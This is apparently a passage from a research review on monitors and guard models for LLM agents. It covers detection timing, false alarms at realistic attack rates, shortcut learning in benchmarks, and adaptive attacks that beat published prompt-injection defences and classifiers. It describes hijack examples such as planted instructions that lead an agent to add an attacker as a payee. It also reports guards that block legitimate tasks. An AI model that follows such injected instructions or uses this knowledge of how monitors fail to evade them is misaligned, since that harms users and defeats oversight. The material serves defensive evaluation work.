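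The failure on injection is therefore stronger evidence than the exact timing scores. Both come from simulated runs in which one model wrote nearly everything. Gemma also had access to the attacker's goal when it played the agent, and sometimes acted on that goal before the user had asked for it, which may have given the monitors earlier clues than real runs would. Pramod and colleagues add that good results on their benchmark don't show how a monitor would perform against an attacker who tries to evade it.

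### Alarms on runs where the agent refuses

A monitor can also raise an alarm about harm that never happens. To test for this, Pramod and colleagues made three copies of each of 548 harmful runs, cut them off just before the agent acted, and added a refusal. When the agent refuses at its first chance to do harm, they count any flag as a false alarm.

Monitors that judged actions flagged 28% to 48% of these runs with most of the models tested, far above the 10% limit for ordinary harmless runs. With every model except the smallest, the whole-conversation monitor scored the refusal message itself between 8.0 and 9.3 out of 10 for suspicion. The agent had just declined to act, so the monitor was apparently reacting to the subject of the refusal.

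Whether it is a mistake to flag a run in which the agent refused depends on how the flag is used. Blocking an agent that has just refused achieves nothing. But someone who is refused help with a phishing campaign may well try again with different wording, so a company has good reason to log the request. It would make sense to use one threshold for stopping an action and another for reviewing an account. With a single threshold, the monitor will interrupt many runs in which the agent was already behaving well.

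### Estimating risk from a partial run

The monitors above ask whether something harmful is happening now. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRACES*, instead try to predict how the run will turn out. After every step t, their detector estimates

qₜ = P(the complete run is unsafe | steps 1 to t)

TRACES uses a separate language model that reads the run as it unfolds. At each step, it takes that model's activations and compares them with a small set of patterns learned from earlier runs. In one pattern, a tool returns irrelevant web pages and the agent continues its analysis anyway. A recurrent network then combines the activations, the pattern scores and the change since the previous step into the estimate qₜ. TRACES raises an alarm when qₜ passes a threshold.

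The difficulty is in the training, because the labels cover only complete runs. If a run is safe, every part of it is safe, so training can push all its scores down. An unsafe run may be perfectly innocent for its first five steps. TRACES therefore gives the "unsafe" label little weight early in such a run and more weight later. It also adds a penalty that applies unless a later step scores higher than an earlier one by at least a margin m:

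L_rank = max(0, m − ℓ_late + ℓ_early)

Here ℓ is the network's raw score before it is converted to a probability. If m is 1, the early score is 0.5 and the late score is 2, the penalty is zero. If both scores are 0.5, the penalty is 1.

Li and colleagues compared this with simpler methods on ATBench, where about half the test runs are unsafe.

| Method | Unsafe runs flagged before the end | Early alarms that were correct |
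|---|---|---|
| Label every part of an unsafe run "unsafe" | 87% | 57% |
| TRACES | 41% | 76% |
| Judge each step separately, then combine | 23% | 96% |

The first method catches the most unsafe runs early, but only 57% of its alarms are correct, which is only slightly better than the roughly 50% it would get by flagging every run. A high early-detection rate therefore means little unless the false alarms are reported too. The Llama-based version of AgentDoG flagged 54.5% of unsafe ATBench runs before the end, more than TRACES did, but TRACES was much better at ranking partial unsafe runs above partial safe ones. The two versions of TRACES scored 78 and 82 on this ranking and AgentDoG scored 63, where guessing would score 50.

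Counting any alarm before the end of a run as early is also a weak standard. In the invoice run, an alarm between the payment and the final reply would count as early, although the money had already gone. One published case comes closer to a useful warning. Over ten steps, an agent collects information about sales leads, stores personal data, uses account credentials and finally creates a checkout session without asking for confirmation. TRACES's estimate jumps at step 6, before the checkout, while AgentDoG's rises only near the end. One selected case can't show whether TRACES predicted the unconfirmed purchase or only responded to the use of credentials.

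### Anticipating the next hazard

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measures the alarm's timing relative to the hazard itself. The detector runs before every tool call and allows, holds or blocks the action. A language model with fixed parameters converts the task, the latest tool output and the proposed action into numbers. A small recurrent network keeps a summary of the run and predicts the situation after the action.

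From that prediction, DreamGuard computes the probability that the action is hazardous in itself and a second score for danger in the next few steps. In training, the target for the second score is 1 at the hazardous step. At d steps before the hazard, for d up to 3, it is

exp(−(d − 1) ÷ 1.5)

This gives 1 one step before the hazard, 0.51 two steps before and 0.26 three steps before. Earlier steps get 0. Because a single early clue is weak, DreamGuard also keeps two running averages of this danger score and combines them with the hazard probability:

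S = 1 − (1 − w₁p₁)(1 − w₂p₂)(1 − w₃p₃)

The weights w control how much each of the three counts, and S rises when any of them is high. DreamGuard blocks an action if the hazard probability alone passes a strict threshold, and holds it if S passes a separate threshold. Lin and colleagues, like Sadhuka and colleagues, set the thresholds from the highest score in each safe run, so the false-alarm rate applies to whole runs.

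A detector succeeds in these tests if its first intervention comes strictly before the first hazardous step. DreamGuard did this in 96.3% of unsafe runs from *SafetyDrift*, by an average of 3.6 steps, and raised false alarms on 3.7% of safe runs. These results are less reliable than they look because the samples appear small (the percentages match 26 of 27 unsafe runs and one of 27 safe runs) and DreamGuard had trained on other runs from the same source. On the security part of ASSEBench, which it had not trained on, it intervened before the first hazardous step in 34.8% of unsafe runs and raised false alarms on 9.8% of safe runs.

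TRACES, which Lin and colleagues retrained on the same data, gave advance warning in 48.4% of those unsafe ASSEBench runs but also flagged 36.1% of the safe ones. Its false-positive rate was at least 20% on all four benchmarks in the study. These are a competitor's results, and TRACES might do better with more varied training data. DreamGuard without its first training stage showed the same trade-off more starkly, giving advance warning in 63% of unsafe runs but flagging 92% of safe ones.

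This measure of success is nearly the opposite of the harm window. Suppose a detector first flags the invoice run at step 3, when the agent has only read the supplier's record. Lin and colleagues would count that flag as a success, but Pramod and colleagues would count it as early. If the first flag comes at step 4, just before the agent changes the record, it falls inside the harm window but does not count as advance warning, even though a detector that checks each call before it runs can prevent the change at that step. The 34.8% therefore leaves out any alarms that came exactly at the hazardous step. DreamGuard flagged 77.2% of the unsafe ASSEBench runs at some point.

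For a detector that blocks actions, the harm window is the better measure, because a block at step 3 would stop an agent that had only read files. Advance warning is more useful when the response is mild, such as checking the next steps with a larger and slower model. Neither measure can be very exact, because two human annotators agreed on the first hazardous step in only 80% to 88% of runs on the three benchmarks without existing step labels.

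### Detectors inside the agent's loop

A recorded run can show when a detector would have raised the alarm, but not how the agent would have responded. The agent might have found a safe route, given up on the task or tried the same thing with another tool. To find out, researchers have to put the detector between a running agent and its tools.

Lin and colleagues did this with GPT-5.1 and simulated tools in 100 cases, 48 of them unsafe. The safety rate on the unsafe cases rose from 19% without a detector to 73% with DreamGuard, while success on the harmless cases fell from 94% to 90%. TS-Guard, the guard model that Mou and colleagues trained for *ToolSafe*, reached 67%, also with 90% success on the harmless cases. The two detectors differ by three cases, too few to show which is better. The test settings also allowed alarms on up to 60% of safe calibration runs, which few companies would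 accept in normal use.

*StepGuard* trains a four-billion-parameter guard model on runs that differ at one decision. Its developers generated an unsafe run, kept everything before the risky step, and wrote two other continuations, one where the agent refuses and one where it notices the risk and finishes the task safely. They also added a harmless run with the same tools. A guard can't separate safe runs from unsafe ones by looking for a sensitive tool or a suspicious email, because these appear in both kinds of run.

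General models often flag safe steps as unsafe. When Mou and colleagues had GPT-4o judge single steps from AgentDojo runs, it flagged every unsafe step and, judging from its published accuracy, about 62% of the safe ones. Treating its middle rating, "potentially unsafe", as safe would cut false alarms to about 21% of safe steps and miss less than 1% of unsafe ones. TS-Guard flagged 89% of unsafe steps and about 7% of safe ones.

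StepGuard then placed several guards in the loop of the same agent, built on Qwen3.6-35B. When a guard flagged a tool call, the system blocked the call and told the agent to reconsider.

| Test | Measure | No guard | TS-Guard | StepGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Successful attacks | 25.1% | 6.2% | 1.2% |
| AgentDojo | User tasks completed | 89.7% | 92.8% | 90.7% |
| AgentDyn | Successful attacks | 21.2% | 13.8% | 9.3% |
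| AgentDyn | User tasks completed | 73.3% | 70.0% | 66.7% |
| AgentHarm | Harm score | 22.8 | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| AgentHarm | Harmless tasks completed | 70.9% | 58.4% | 52.8% |

On AgentDojo, StepGuard stopped almost all the attacks without disrupting the user's tasks. AgentDyn is harder because its tasks are longer and outside material sometimes contains instructions that the agent ought to follow. Nearly half of the AgentDyn attacks that worked without a guard still worked with StepGuard. On AgentHarm, where the harmful requests come from the user, StepGuard cut the harm score by 85%, but the agent completed a quarter fewer harmless tasks than it did without a guard. ShieldAgent had the lowest harm score, 1.3, but let the agent complete only 18.7% of the harmless tasks.

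StepGuard's false alarms help explain the lost work. Its developers read all 307 that it raised on recorded data. In 44%, the agent had used a sensitive tool for a legitimate purpose, and in another 26% it had encountered something suspicious and handled it safely. So the matched training examples reduced these mistakes but did not eliminate them.

Training can also change how readily a guard blocks. Standard reinforcement learning produced a version of StepGuard that blocked too often, so the developers gave more weight to whichever class, safe or unsafe, the guard was getting wrong more often. This raised task completion by 5.4 percentage points on AgentDojo and 6.7 on AgentDyn, while the share of attacks that got through rose by only 0.3 points on each, which is a good trade for a company whose agents mostly do legitimate work.

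For the faster guards, the added delay is a smaller problem than wrongful blocks. A StepGuard check takes 0.6 seconds, and an AgentDojo task needs about four, for a total of 2.5 seconds, or 7% of the task's running time. DreamGuard averages 25 milliseconds per check. GuardAgent, which reasons with a language model, took about six seconds per check in Lin and colleagues' tests, so four checks would add about 25 seconds, a delay people would notice.

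### Stopping the run or giving the agent feedback

The response to an alarm affects the results as much as the detector does. Mou and colleagues compared two systems that used TS-Guard. One ended the run at the first alarm, while the other refused the proposed call, gave the agent the guard's analysis and let it continue.

| AgentDojo | Successful attacks, GPT-4o | Tasks completed, GPT-4o | Successful attacks, Qwen2.5-14B | Tasks completed, Qwen2.5-14B |
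|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 56.2% | 26.9% | 17.6% | 42.6% |
| End the run | 0.95% | 20.8% | 1.05% | 36.5% |
| Give feedback | 1.16% | 42.8% | 1.79% | 42.7% |

With GPT-4o, giving the agent feedback was almost as safe as ending the run, and the agent completed twice as many tasks. It also completed more tasks than it did with no guard, because an unguarded agent wastes effort on the attacker's task. The average number of steps per task fell from 6.4 to 3.8, although the feedback increased the model's input text by 36%.

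The comparison is slightly biased towards feedback, since the system that ended runs also used a separate injection filter, which may have stopped some harmless tasks. GPT-4o also had a lot of room for improvement. The newer agent in the StepGuard test completed about 90% of AgentDojo tasks without any guard, so feedback could not have doubled its completion rate. With Qwen2.5-14B, feedback restored the completion rate to its unguarded level, which was still six points higher than when runs were ended.

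An explanation helps the agent more than a bare refusal does. On Agent Security Bench, another collection of attacks on agents, planted instructions succeeded against Qwen2.5-14B in 86.5% of cases without a guard. The rate fell to 26% when the agent received only TS-Guard's safety rating, and to 7% when it received the full analysis, which covers the run so far and any link to an attack.

*StepGuard* leaves the guard's reasoning out of its feedback, and attacks on AgentDojo still succeeded only 1.2% of the time. Perhaps a more capable agent can work out why the system blocked a call. Leaving out the reasoning may also have handicapped TS-Guard, which let through 6.2% of attacks in *StepGuard*'s test and 1.2% in its developers' test with GPT-4o. The two tests used different agents, so the missing reasoning is only one possible cause of the difference.

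Feedback makes sense when the user is honest, because an agent that learns an instruction came from a stranger's email can ignore it and continue the user's task. If the user is the attacker, the agent may repeat the explanation in its reply, which helps the attacker rephrase the request. The difference was small on AgentHarm, where GPT-4o refused 94.3% of harmful requests with feedback and 96.6% when an alarm ended the run, but that test didn't give users a second try. A company that suspects the user should therefore end the run without a detailed explanation and review the account. It should keep fuller feedback for agents that an outsider has misled or that have exceeded their instructions.

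## Tests with rare attacks, new tools and new data

Many benchmarks contain about as many harmful runs as harmless ones, and detectors often train on runs from the same source as the test runs. At a company that installs a detector, by contrast, attacks are a small and unknown share of runs, and the agents use tools that the detector's developers never saw.

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, measured how much these differences matter. They began by auditing eleven evaluations of detectors that read agents' runs, including Advani's evaluation of Trajectory Guard. In test sets that also included normal runs, attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the runs, and no evaluation varied that share. Only four evaluations reported AUROC or another measure that covers all thresholds. Six never tested the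 detector on data from a second source, and the other five did so only in part. Only one, the evaluation of a detector called Praetor, used adaptive attackers. The audit relied on targeted searches, so it may have missed better evaluations.

### Two collections of hijacked runs

The study is about prompt injection, and a detector must tell whether planted instructions redirected the agent. Most of the data come from a benchmark in *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026), which consists of 12,536 invented runs in email, banking, web browsing, coding and medicine. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, generated all of the runs, including the agent's reasoning and the tools' results.

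| Kind of run | Number | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 4,000 | The agent does the user's task |
| Full hijack | 3,136 | Every step after the injection serves the attacker |
| Partial hijack | 1,500 | The agent serves the attacker for one or two steps, then notices and returns to the task |
| Delayed hijack | 900 | The agent carries on with the task and later slips in one step for the attacker |
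| Failed attack | 1,500 | The agent reads the planted instructions and refuses |
| Hard negative | 1,500 | Everything is legitimate but looks suspicious |

In one full hijack, a bank customer wants to apply for a loan and check the fees. The fee lookup returns a fake security policy along with the fees, and the agent adds the attacker as a payee. In one hard negative, an email thread contains a request to forward a document to an audit address, but the address belongs to the user's own company.

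Pinjari and Saint-Germain had Llama, which had written the hard negatives, review the finished runs. It rejected 1,494 of the 1,500 hard negatives, typically because they contained suspicious content. A manual check of 1,200 runs found 99.6% of them correctly labelled, so the fault lay in Llama's review.

The second collection consists of AgentDojo runs by five models from 2024 and early 2025. These runs record what working agents did, whereas AgentDrift's were invented. Abbasi and colleagues used 2,294 runs with a successful attack and 392 with no attack, and set aside another 4,987 in which the attack failed. One version of GPT-4o produced 81% of the runs with successful attacks, so the collection is less varied than its size suggests.

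### From tool counts to AlignmentCheck

The simplest detector in the study is a logistic regression on ten numbers that describe the agent's behaviour without identifying specific tools. They include the number of steps, the number of different tools, and the share of calls to tools whose names contain words such as "send" or "delete". Like TACIT's linear probe, the regression multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the results. A second version, the combined regression, also uses the number of times the agent called each known tool.

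A small recurrent network receives the same ten numbers and the order of the tool calls. It represents each known tool with its own list of 32 numbers and all unknown tools with one shared list.

Unlike these three detectors, two others read what the tools returned. The word-based detector is a logistic regression on the words and word pairs in a run. It gives more weight to words that appear in few runs. The step-embedding detector represents each step's meaning in numbers, as Trajectory Guard does, and passes the sequence to a small transformer, the kind of network that language models use. It follows a design that *DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) tested on AgentDrift. That design reached an F1 of 98.3% and flagged none of 218 failed attacks. The code was not public, so Abbasi and colleagues rebuilt the detector and got an F1 of 97.3% under slightly different conditions.

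The last detector, AlignmentCheck, was not trained on either collection. It is a prompted monitor from LlamaFirewall, Meta's open-source security system for agents. After each action, a language model reads the user's request and what the agent has done so far, then judges whether the newest action serves an aim that didn't come from the user. A single "yes" flags the run. Like Anthropic's classifier for its coding agent, AlignmentCheck does not receive the tools' results. Abbasi and colleagues ran the published instructions on the open Llama 3.3 70B and on Claude Sonnet 5.5.

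Each trained detector used a threshold that flagged 80% of the attacks in the training data. This threshold was never adjusted on test runs, because a company has no labelled test set for tuning a detector. AlignmentCheck used its own rule.

### When attacks are rare

The next table shows results on 1,656 AgentDrift test runs, half of them attacks. The last column shows the precision each detector would have if 2% of runs were attacks, calculated from its error rates using the base-rate arithmetic that Axelsson applied to intrusion detection.

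| Detector | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural regression | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 5.4% |
| Combined regression | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Recurrent network | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% |
| Word-based detector | 0.999 | 76.3% | 0% | 100% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude | 0.817 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% |

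Despite its AUROC of 0.879, the combined regression would raise 203 alarms in 1,000 runs with 20 attacks, and only about 15 would be real. If one run in 1,000 were an attack, only 0.4% of its alarms would be real. The recurrent network raises about three false alarms for every real one, but it catches only 68% of attacks because its threshold didn't carry over perfectly from the training runs.

The word-based detector raised no false alarms in 825 harmless runs, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.4%, at which precision would be 77%. Its near-perfect score also reflects the particulars of AgentDrift more than those of attacks, as tests on other data show.

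Precision depends on the harmless runs as well as the attacks. The combined regression flags 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs but 38.7% of hard negatives. At 2% prevalence, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless runs were ordinary and 3.9% if they were all hard negatives. An accounts department that regularly forwards invoices and changes payment details would therefore get many more false alarms than a team that mostly summarises documents, even with the same detector and the same share of attacks. Precision figures from two papers at 2% prevalence are comparable only if the papers use similar harmless runs.

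To compare whole detectors instead of single thresholds, Abbasi and colleagues used a version of average precision that takes prevalence into account:

A(π) = Σₖ (Rₖ − Rₖ₋₁) × Pₖ(π)

The sum runs over the thresholds from strictest to loosest. Rₖ is recall at threshold k, and Pₖ(π) is the precision there if a share π of all runs is harmful. Each gain in recall is weighted by the precision at that threshold. A detector that guesses at random scores about π. The combined regression's score falls from 0.52 when 10% of runs are harmful to 0.23 at 2% and 0.16 at 1%, while its AUROC stays at 0.879.

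The formula also makes better use of scarce data. An earlier version of the study discarded attacks until they made up the desired share of the test set, which made the margin of error at a 2% share about two and a half times as wide.

### When the tools are new

Testing only on tasks absent from training did not measurably change the performance of either the combined regression or the recurrent network. In an earlier evaluation of a detector called MCPShield, the same kind of test lowered AUROC from 0.898 to 0.640 with features based on tool names. The results may differ because all tasks within an AgentDrift field use the same set of tools, so a new task there brings no new tools.

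New tools had a much larger effect. Abbasi and colleagues define tool coverage as the share of tool calls in a test that use a tool found in the harmless training runs. They lowered coverage by hiding the names of randomly chosen tools at test time, leaving the runs otherwise unchanged.

| Detector | AUROC, all tools known | AUROC, no tools known | False-positive rate, all known | False-positive rate, none known |
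|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural regression | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28% | 28% |
| Combined regression | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19% | 66% |
| Recurrent network | 0.936 | 0.674 | 5% | 74% |

As coverage falls, the ranking gradually changes until it is completely reversed, and the detector that was best with familiar tools is the worst. At 78% coverage, the combined regression is still ahead of the behavioural one, by 0.853 to 0.830. At 48%, the two are level, and the recurrent network has also lost its lead. A company whose agents make half their calls to tools that are new to the detector may therefore be better off with the cruder detector.

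The cause is partly a fault in how such detectors handle missing information. If a run contains no known tools, all the tool counts in the combined regression are zero. The regression rescales every count by its average and spread in the training data, so these zeros become a fixed set of values c, and the score of every such run is

g = w_B · z_B + (w_A · c + b)

Here z_B holds the ten behavioural numbers after rescaling, w_B and w_A are the weights for behaviour and tools, and b is a constant. The part in brackets is the same for every run, so runs differ only in the behavioural part. But the behavioural weights were trained jointly with the tool weights, and on their own they rank runs less well than the weights of a regression trained only on behaviour.

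The fixed part also raises scores. When Abbasi and colleagues trained on four fields and tested on the fifth, which has entirely different tools, the tool term w_A · c added between 1.65 and 1.90 to the score of every run, harmless or hijacked. That multiplies the estimated odds of an attack by five to seven. The tool term raised the score this much in only 11% to 15% of training runs.

The recurrent network has the same problem, but worse. Its numbers for an unknown tool stay untrained because no training run includes such a tool. In the fields left out of training, the tool part of the network raised the average score of harmless runs by 6.5, which multiplies the estimated odds by more than 600.

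To remedy this, the researchers trained another copy of the network with dropout, replacing a random fifth of the tools with the "unknown" entry. This copy did slightly better than the original when all the tools were known (0.943) and much better when none were (0.794). Its false-positive rate stayed between 5% and 7% at every level of coverage.

Detectors that read text do better with new tools because they can use the meaning of a tool's name, such as "send_patient_message". In the tests on fields left out of training, the word-based detector had an AUROC of at least 0.98, the step-embedding detector 0.90 to 0.96, and AlignmentCheck with Llama 0.83 to 0.93. AlignmentCheck also depends on tool names, and hiding all of them lowered its AUROC from 0.856 to 0.765.

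Good ranking doesn't guarantee a usable threshold. The step-embedding detector's false-positive rate rose from 0.1% on familiar fields to between 5% and 11% in medicine, coding and web browsing. Its scores shifted the other way in banking and email, where recall fell from 80% to 35% and 62% respectively. A company that installed it wouldn't know in advance whether to expect more false alarms or more missed cases.

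Resetting the threshold with unlabelled runs from the new field helps only partly. The researchers used 200 such runs to set the threshold so that detectors flagged the same share of runs as before. This lowered the combined regression's false-positive rate to between 22% and 31%, but when only 2% of runs were attacks, the recurrent network's recall fell to between 12% and 27%.

AgentDrift is an extreme test of new tools because its five fields share no tools. In a similar experiment on AgentDojo that left out one setting at a time, the combined regression did not consistently do worse than the behavioural one. The exact crossing point, at about half the tools, is probably specific to these detectors and this benchmark. The failure of untrained inputs is more general, since any detector with a separate entry for each tool must handle tools it has never seen.

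### When the data come from another benchmark

For the hardest test, Abbasi and colleagues trained the detectors on AgentDrift and tested them on the AgentDojo runs. Only 7 of AgentDojo's 67 tools occur in AgentDrift. As a control, they trained the same kinds of detector on AgentDojo and tested them on other user tasks from that benchmark.

| Detector | AUROC on AgentDojo after training on AgentDrift | After training on AgentDojo |
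|---|---|---|
| Behavioural regression | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| Combined regression | 0.47 | 0.80 |
| Recurrent network | 0.51 | 0.84 |
| Step-embedding detector | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| Word-based detector | 0.52 | 1.00 |

None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift did measurably better than guessing, although two had previously been nearly perfect. The combined regression flagged 22.4% of harmless runs and 22.5% of hijacked ones. TACIT had also lost most of its lead over AgentDoG on unfamiliar sources, but this failure was more severe.

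The control shows that the AgentDojo runs contain enough information to detect hijacking, so the recurrent network and the two text-reading detectors score low because they fail to transfer. The behavioural regression is a less clear case, because it reaches only 0.74 even after training on AgentDojo. This suggests that its ten numbers describe hijacks there poorly.

The result again depends on which runs count as harmless. Adding the 4,987 failed attacks, which the agent resisted, to the harmless runs raised the transferred detectors' results to between 0.57 and 0.65, because the detectors tended to give failed attacks lower scores than ordinary runs. A paper could report that the same detectors transfer weakly or not at all, depending on whether it counts failed attacks as harmless.

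AlignmentCheck did much better, with an AUROC of 0.930 on Llama and 0.934 on Claude. It also distinguished successful attacks from failed ones fairly well, flagging 21% of the failed attacks with Llama and 6% with Claude, compared with 31% for the word-based detector trained on AgentDojo. These results may slightly overstate AlignmentCheck's performance, because Meta had evaluated its instructions on AgentDojo and may have refined them with that benchmark in mind.

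AlignmentCheck may raise too many false alarms to be usable when attacks are rare. With Llama, it flagged 90.0% of hijacked AgentDojo runs and 17.3% of harmless ones. If 2% of runs were hijacked, its precision would be 9.6%, or more than nine false alarms for every real one. With Claude, it flagged only 3.8% of harmless runs, and precision would be 32%. But that 3.8% comes from about 15 flagged runs out of 392, so precision could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 59%. For half of its alarms with Claude to be real, it would have to flag only 1.8% of harmless runs, or about seven of the 392.

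Some of those false alarms may be easy to remove. Claude refused to give a judgement 174 times, and the published rule counts unreadable answers, including refusals, as flags. Excluding the refusals lowered the false-positive rate from 3.8% to 2.8%.

However, the version with Claude flagged 31.3% of harmless AgentDrift runs. Claude therefore did worse than Llama on AgentDrift, despite doing better on the other benchmark. Llama may have had an advantage on AgentDrift because it had generated the runs. The difference could equally come from the kind of harmless runs in the AgentDrift test, more than a quarter of which are hard negatives.

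Before making any AlignmentCheck calls, Abbasi and colleagues registered a prediction that the monitor's own rule would give a precision clearly below 50% on both benchmarks. The prediction held with Llama but failed with Claude on AgentDojo, where the upper end of the range was 59%. Because they registered the prediction in advance, this result is more credible than the rest of the study, which they planned partly after seeing related results.

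### Shortcut learning

If a detector is nearly perfect on one benchmark and no better than chance on another, it has probably learned a cue that separates the classes in the first dataset but has no necessary connection with hijacking. Researchers call this shortcut learning.

Such cues are easy to find in the word-based detector because anyone can inspect the weight it gives each word. On AgentDrift, its strongest sign that a run was not an attack was the token "2026", which appears in 74% of benign training runs and 85% of failed attacks but only 5% of successful ones. The date has nothing to do with whether an agent follows an attacker's instructions. The difference in frequency probably reflects the different instructions Llama received for writing each kind of run. Removing all digits hardly changed the detector's AUROC, so many other words must carry the same information.

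AgentDojo has a different shortcut. Five fixed phrases from its attacks appear in 99.6% of hijacked runs, 94.7% of failed attacks and none of the runs without an attack. Searching for those phrases gives an AUROC of 0.998. A detector can therefore score almost perfectly by recognising that an attack is present, without checking whether the agent obeyed it. Neither this shortcut nor AgentDrift's works on the other dataset.

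Pinjari and Saint-Germain reported several more shortcuts in their own benchmark. About 29% of the planted instructions name an address at the same invented company, and three quarters of the hard negatives mention $5,000. Parallel jobs generated the runs, and in four of the five fields most jobs invented their own users and contacts. As a result, a program that looked up only the invented people in each test run and ignored the agent's actions labelled 86.1% of runs correctly, compared with 55.8% for always guessing the larger class.

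Abbasi and colleagues tested the effect of that last shortcut by putting different invented people in the training and test sets, and found no measurable drop in AUROC. Fixing one known flaw in a benchmark may therefore do little if a detector has other cues to use.

The attacks are also less varied than their labels. The benchmark assigns each attack one of six goals, such as stealing data, damaging something or giving the agent a false premise. For every goal, 47% to 57% of the runs involve a message to an outside address, which should be common only for data theft. In banking, which has no tool for sending messages, Llama kept trying to send them, and the generator stopped after 256 valid full hijacks instead of the planned 720. A detector trained on these runs learns from many versions of one kind of theft and few attacks like the invoice fraud.

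DriftNet's F1 of 98.3% is weak evidence that it would work elsewhere. Pinjari and Saint-Germain acknowledge that all their data are synthetic and come from one model. They tested on new tasks and checked that the result did not depend on one lucky choice of settings. These are good precautions, but neither rules out a shortcut present throughout the dataset. The rebuilt version's AUROC fell from 0.998 on AgentDrift to 0.48 on AgentDojo, which suggests that such shortcuts account for much of its success.

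Attackers also control some of the cues. Changing one of them cut the combined regression's recall on AgentDrift from 0.771 to 0.033, but nobody tested whether the changed attacks would still fool an agent.

AlignmentCheck is less exposed to these shortcuts because it wasn't trained on either benchmark and isn't given the tools' results. It also checks whether the action serves the user's request, which is close to the definition of a hijack. This may explain why it transfers, but the study can't separate the effect of this check from the effect of using a large, general model that had no exposure to the benchmark's runs. A large model trained on AgentDrift might have learned the same shortcuts as the small ones.

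Prompted monitors can still get misleading scores. In AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), the same monitor missed from 0.2% to 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the researchers generated the test attacks.

### What a sound evaluation reports

A company choosing a detector needs to know at least its precision at a realistic attack prevalence and at a threshold that the developers set without using the test data. Abbasi and colleagues recommend reporting this precision for several prevalences between 1% and 10%, alongside AUROC. A study of even rarer attacks needs thousands of harmless runs to measure the false-positive rate precisely enough.

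Averages can hide large differences between kinds of run, so the researchers also want false-positive rates for each kind of harmless run and recall for each kind of attack. For example, Pinjari and Saint-Germain used AgentDrift to test a simple detector with six features, including outside recipients and suspicious words. It caught 55% of all attacks, but only 23% of delayed hijacks and 8% of partial ones, compared with 88% of full hijacks. The two low rates would matter most to an attacker who needs only one unauthorised payment.

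Researchers should report an evaluation's tool coverage and include a test where many tools are new. They should also run a simple word-based detector as a check on the benchmark. If that detector scores 0.999, a score of 0.998 from a more sophisticated one is not evidence that it has learned anything about agents. When a detector fails on a second benchmark, researchers should also train it on that benchmark to find out whether the problem is the transfer or the detector itself. Monitors that need no training should go through the same tests under their own decision rules, because AlignmentCheck's false-alarm rate could not be predicted from its AUROC of 0.93.

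The study's evidence for these recommendations is uneven. The arithmetic of rare attacks applies to any detector with the stated error rates. But the study found the failure to transfer on only one pair of benchmarks, tested in one direction, from synthetic runs to recorded ones. The benchmarks differ in their tools, attacks, labels and agents, so it is not yet clear which difference caused the failure, and a detector trained on several varied sources might transfer better. Neither benchmark contains traffic from a company's own agents, and the AgentDojo runs come from models that are now several generations old.

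Abbasi and colleagues also scored every run after it had finished, so a monitor that has to stop an action in time could do worse. They assumed that the attacker does not adapt to the detector. Recall could be even lower against an attacker who knows which cues the detector uses.

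## Experiments with attackers who know the detector

Most published detector scores come from attacks that weren't written to evade the detector being tested. But an attacker whose first attempt fails can try a different one. Experiments with adaptive attackers measure how much such changes help.

### Twelve defences that failed

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, raised the rate above 90% for most of the twelve.

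The researchers used three automated methods that each improve an attack over many attempts, and an online competition with more than 500 human participants. For each defence, they chose the automated method they thought most likely to work. The attacker's access ranged from a model's internal parameters to its final output alone. The researchers deliberately allowed a lot of computing power, because they wanted to know whether anyone could break a defence, regardless of how much computing it took. They also checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure that none had succeeded only by exploiting flaws in the scoring.

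| Defence | What it does | Success of automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after outside material | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an instruction optimised to prevent harmful answers | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to resist jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to resist injections | Every case tested |
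| MetaSecAlign | Trains a model for agents to resist injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classify text as safe or unsafe | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifies text as safe or unsafe | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether outside text distracts a model from a secret task | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge |

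The rows do not rank the defences, because the researchers mostly kept each defence's original test. The contrast with fixed attacks is clearer. AgentDojo's own attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and MetaSecAlign had reported a 2% success rate.

Four of the twelve defences are stand-alone detectors. Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small language models fine-tuned on harmless prompts and known attacks, and Model Armor is a proprietary Google product. After each attempt, the automated attacker received the detector's confidence score as well as its verdict, which is more than most real attackers would get. Many of the successful injections looked harmless out of context, so the detectors could have caught them only by also flagging far more harmless text.

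Human testers did even better than the automated search on a selected subset of scenarios and defences, together succeeding in all cases, compared with 69% for the search. A scenario counted as beaten if any participant beat it, so the 100% success rate doesn't measure what one person could do. The participants had only limited information and feedback, so their success didn't depend on unrealistic access to the detector's scores.

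Nasr and colleagues concede that detectors are easy to install and can block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. They call detectors a useful but limited part of a wider defence. This view is consistent with judging a defence by Kerckhoffs's principle, because a filter that stops copied attacks saves work even if a determined attacker can get past it.

### Whether the result carries over to whole runs

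The four detectors read pieces of text rather than whole runs. An attacker who plants an instruction in an invoice controls every word that such a detector reads, and can keep rewording it until the score drops. A detector of whole runs also reads what the agent does, and the attack depends on the agent taking a particular action. However the forger words the invoice, the €2,400 has to reach the forger's account. A detector that compares the new account number with the old one doesn't need to recognise the wording.

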